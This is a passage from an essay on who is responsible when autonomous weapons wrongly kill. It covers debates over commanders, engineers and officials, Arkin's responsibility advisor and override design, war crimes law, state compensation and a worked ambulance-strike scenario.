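Critics have paid more attention to the premise about the commander. Some philosophers answer that she controls the risk even when she doesn't control the particular attack. Suppose she orders a robot to patrol a valley, and it bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. On a strict definition, she controls an outcome only if it would happen whenever she gave the order in similar circumstances, and would not happen if she didn't give it. She didn't control the bombing, because the same order might easily have led to a different attack or to none. But she did control whether the robot endangered anyone in the valley, so others can demand that she explain why she accepted that risk.

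This shows that she must answer for her decision, but not that she deserves blame. If the danger was tiny and the mission important, she may owe only an explanation and perhaps an apology. Sparrow could also object that the relatives want someone to answer for the deaths and not just for a risk. But people don't usually separate the two so strictly. If a drunk driver kills a cyclist, we hold him responsible for the death, although he controlled only the risk.

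Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They agree that gaps in responsibility can exist. Their example is the murder of the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993 by two ten-year-old boys, whose parents, they assume, could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, and his lieutenants were responsible for the killings by children the group had abducted and armed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it, such as a car to a learner who will drive it alone. Simpson and Müller say the same of arming a robot that is nearly, but not quite, able to make its own decisions.

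That argument is convincing against a careless army, but less so against one that has tested its robot in thousands of trials. Such an army is more like an examiner who passes a learner driver after a thorough test, and who has not been negligent if the driver then hits someone.

### Replies about the machine and about accidents

The premise about the machine depends on what counts as punishment. An army could damage a robot, lock it up or, if it earned wages, dock them. Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that made people feel sympathy or remorse. If it could, losing it would be as serious as losing a soldier, and the army would no longer have its main reason for building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. An army can still ground a faulty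 weapon to protect future victims, but this doesn't punish anyone.

The first premise is weaker. Armies already cause deaths for which nobody deserves blame, and Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects only to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Simpson and Müller reply that engineers regularly build things that may kill people without anyone being to blame. A bridge built to a reasonable standard, which they call its tolerance level, may still collapse in a once-in-300-years flood. The deaths are then nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

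One bad reaction to a medicine doesn't show that anything is wrong. If regulators accept hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, they have to count many patients to tell whether the drug meets that standard. Simpson and Müller hold that the drug's maker may not be to blame for the harm but is still responsible for it, because the maker knowingly sells a drug that can cause such harm.

Weapons can work the same way. If an army accepts one wrongful attack in 1,000 and carries out 10,000 attacks, it should expect about ten wrongful ones. Perhaps no one is to blame for any particular one, but whoever chose the rate can be made to defend it. However, people who drive across a bridge benefit from it, whereas an ambulance crew in enemy territory gets only the danger from the weapon. Simpson and Müller themselves think the main moral issue is whether a robot distributes risk fairly. A defence ministry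 therefore needs a better reason for its error rate than the cost of a more reliable weapon.

These replies show that deaths without a culprit don't by themselves rule out a weapon. But the replies don't help much when many people have each made a small mistake. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility in the military chain of command, where a commander can share it with the weapon's creators and her civilian and military superiors. Suppose a tester skips a few trials, an official doesn't ask why, and an operator lets a munition search for 12 minutes instead of 10. If they split the blame, each share may be too small for anyone to pursue. But they can each be fully responsible, as two people are when they push a car off a cliff together. A court still has to establish what each person knew and did, which is harder with 50 people than with two.

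### The responsibility advisor

Arkin's solution is to settle who is responsible before the mission starts. The responsibility advisor that Arkin and colleagues added to his robot architecture takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters his name, his military identification number and the date of his last training. A server checks them.
2. He chooses a mission from a list that his superiors have approved.
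3. He reads each obligation to use force in plain language, with related cases from the news, and accepts it by ticking a box.
4. He does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since his training.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor then passes the rules to the ethical governor. During the mission, one operator can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason. Making the robot fire when the governor has blocked it takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, who each enter a code. The screen lists every rule they would break, and the operator must acknowledge each one. The system logs the override and reports it to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues also want the report to go to military lawyers and international authorities. They say it may be wiser to leave out the option to override a block.

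Their override formula has a flaw. It allows the robot to fire when the governor permits the attack or the operator has switched the override on, but not when both are true. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a lorry, and the operator switches the override on to stop it. A moment later the software recognizes the lorry as an ambulance, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the formula now allows the robot to fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software also records whether the operator meant to stop an attack or to force one. Otherwise the log would show that the operator overrode the governor just before the robot hit an ambulance, even though he was trying to stop the attack.

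An operator who signs after reading that the munition may search only open roads can't later say that nobody told him. But his signature can't make him responsible for a defect that the manufacturer hid from him, and he may have ticked the boxes without reading them carefully. Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor by having an experimenter play a naive user. The test showed that the right rules appeared on the screen, but not that real operators would understand or follow them.

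Some philosophers would go further and let a person of high rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does, as a condition of holding office. Ministers sometimes resign over failures they didn't cause, so the idea has precedent. It could give the victims' relatives someone who must face them and explain. It would not justify imprisoning someone who had done nothing wrong. Whoever accepts responsibility should be senior enough to refuse the weapon, because a sergeant who can't change any of the robot's rules is more likely to become a scapegoat.

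Arkin and colleagues have a better reply to Matthias, who wrote that people can always check and correct facts and rules that a machine stores in symbolic form. The governor stores its rules this way, and the team kept learning software out of the ethical components, except for changes that the operator can inspect between missions. Investigators could therefore see exactly which rule applied and who wrote it, which reduces the responsibility gap. But the governor also depends on software to recognize an ambulance, and today that software is usually a learned model, so these constraints don't reduce the gap for recognition errors.

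### What criminal law can reach

Most war crimes require a guilty mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to attack medical vehicles marked with a protective emblem, but only if the attack is intentional. Under the statute's general rule, a person knows about a consequence if he is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so carelessness is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in 2003, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

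After the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. Its investigators concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The aircraft had a human crew, so autonomous weapons did not create this gap in criminal responsibility, though they may lead to more deaths like these.

Command responsibility is also limited because a robot can't have a guilty mind. Under this doctrine, a commander is guilty if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing crimes and failed to do what she reasonably could to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a robot can't commit one. The "should have known" standard, which covers some carelessness, therefore can't make her guilty for the robot's actions alone. She can still be guilty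 of failing to stop a human operator who deliberately misuses the robot.

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* reports that Neha Jain, a legal scholar, has surveyed doctrines that might help close the gap. Many legal systems treat a person who uses a child to commit a crime as the real perpetrator. A commander who sends a munition to destroy ambulances is guilty for the same reason, just as she would be if she had used a rifle. According to *Warfare*, the person who decided to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but the case for a responsibility gap is strongest when the machine does something unpredictable.

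National law can punish less serious faults. A military court can convict an officer of neglecting her duty, and prosecutors in many countries can charge manslaughter when gross carelessness kills someone. These charges are often fairer than a war crimes charge because they match what the person did, but they depend on a government prosecuting its own people.

### What states and companies must pay

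Under both the Hague Convention of 1907 and Additional Protocol I, a state must pay compensation if it violates the law of armed conflict, and it is responsible for all acts of its armed forces. State responsibility is much better suited to robots than criminal law because nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was guilty.

In practice, payment is slow and depends on governments. Victims usually can't sue a foreign state over its military operations, so their own government has to bring the claim. In 2022, in a case begun in 1999, the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in a war that ended in 2003. States may also pay without admitting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

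Some of those families also sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. An American appeals court dismissed their claims in 1992, partly because Congress had kept claims about combat out of the courts. Contractors have another defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988, after a Marine drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. A military contractor is not liable for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

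The requirement to warn gives companies a good reason to report defects. But if a company reports a defect and officials accept it, the victims may be unable to recover anything from either.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 making states liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. She argued that autonomous weapons might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should pay for such serious violations. She saw a need for new law, as in the Industrial Revolution, when dangerous machines encouraged the growth of modern tort law.

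A scheme that made states pay only for deaths caused by autonomous weapons could give them a financial reason to send infantry instead, even where infantry would wrongly kill more civilians. Crootof's broader 2022 proposal avoids this because states would pay for civilian harm in war whatever weapon caused it, including harm from lawful attacks. That is fairer to victims, who lose just as much either way. Governments have shown little sign of wanting to take on this expense, though, and some might treat payment as permission to kill civilians, so the scheme would have to work alongside criminal law.

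### The ambulance

Suppose a munition searches for military lorries and is built not to attack anything it recognizes as an ambulance. Officials have approved it for ten-minute searches of roads far from any hospital. It attacks an ambulance with a red crescent on its roof and kills the driver, a nurse and two patients. Who is at fault depends on what happened before the launch.

Perhaps officials waived the trials with ambulances because the army needed the munition urgently, then told commanders that it "avoids ambulances". The waiver might have been defensible if they had admitted that nobody had tested whether the munition could do this. Giving commanders a false reassurance is not defensible, and a commander who reasonably believed it has done nothing wrong.

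If the officials did ask for trials but engineers removed the bad results from the report, the engineers and any managers who knew are mainly at fault. The company can't use the *Boyle* defence because it hid the danger. Even so, the victims' families may still be unable to sue over an attack in combat. The army can sue the company for deceiving it, and prosecutors can charge fraud.

The table assumes only one failure in each case.

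| What happened | Who controlled it | Who is at fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials waived the trials and gave false reassurance | The officials | The officials | Dismissal or a charge of neglect; the state owes compensation |
| Engineers hid a known defect | The engineers and their managers | Those who hid it | Fraud charges, perhaps manslaughter; the state owes compensation and can sue the company |
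| The commander used the munition outside its limits | The commander | The commander | Court martial, or a war crimes trial if she had the necessary knowledge; the state owes compensation |
| Everyone took due care | Nobody controlled the mistake, but officials accepted the risk | Nobody | Perhaps a voluntary payment; a right to compensation under Crootof's broader scheme |

The commander's liability depends largely on how likely the mistake was and whether she knew how likely it was. Suppose trials showed that the munition fails to recognize 2% of ambulances and attacks any it fails to recognize. If one ambulance passes during an approved search, the chance of an attack on it is 2%. If she leaves munitions searching beside a hospital while 60 ambulances pass, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Leaving them there is reckless, but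 an ICC judge might not find that she knew an attack *would* happen. After 200 ambulances the chance is 98%, and it would be hard for her to deny that she expected an attack.

The hardest case for the relatives is one in which everyone took care. Mud may have covered the red crescent, and the munition may have been well within its approved error rate. Lawyers disagree about whether such an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law. If it doesn't, the state has no duty to pay, although the family has lost as much as in the other cases. The state should pay anyway, because it accepted a known error rate for its own military benefit.

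### Whether constraints narrow the gap

A built-in constraint makes fault easier to prove because investigators can check whether the software was the approved version, whether anyone had switched the constraint off, and whether the munition was inside its permitted area. Without a constraint, they would have to argue about what a weapon could reasonably be expected to recognize. Leveringhaus and Giacca want designers to ensure that people can always tell who programmed a robot and why it acted as it did. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, says that human decisions under stress have always been opaque and that AI systems can keep better records of them. It adds that an audit trail does not absolve the commander.

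A log entry such as "lorry, 97% certain" records how the software labelled the vehicle, but not that a red crescent was visible on its roof, so investigators need the original video too. The army that fired the munition usually holds both, and it should have to send copies to someone outside the unit, as Arkin's team proposed for overrides.

Constraints also give people new excuses. The commander can say she relied on the constraint, the officials that they relied on the company's tests, and the engineers that they built what the officials ordered. People who made mistakes could also escape blame if others blamed the robot itself, and *On the moral responsibility of military robots* (Hellström, 2012) suggests that people may come to do this as robots do more on their own.

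On balance, constraints narrow the gap if the army names the people who set the error rate, approved the role and ordered the launch, and tells each of them what the constraint can't do. Otherwise, constraints may well widen the gap. A commander who sends an unconstrained munition to search beside a hospital has almost no excuse. If the munition has a constraint, she can say she thought the ambulances were safe, and a court could reject this only if someone had told her about the 2% error rate.
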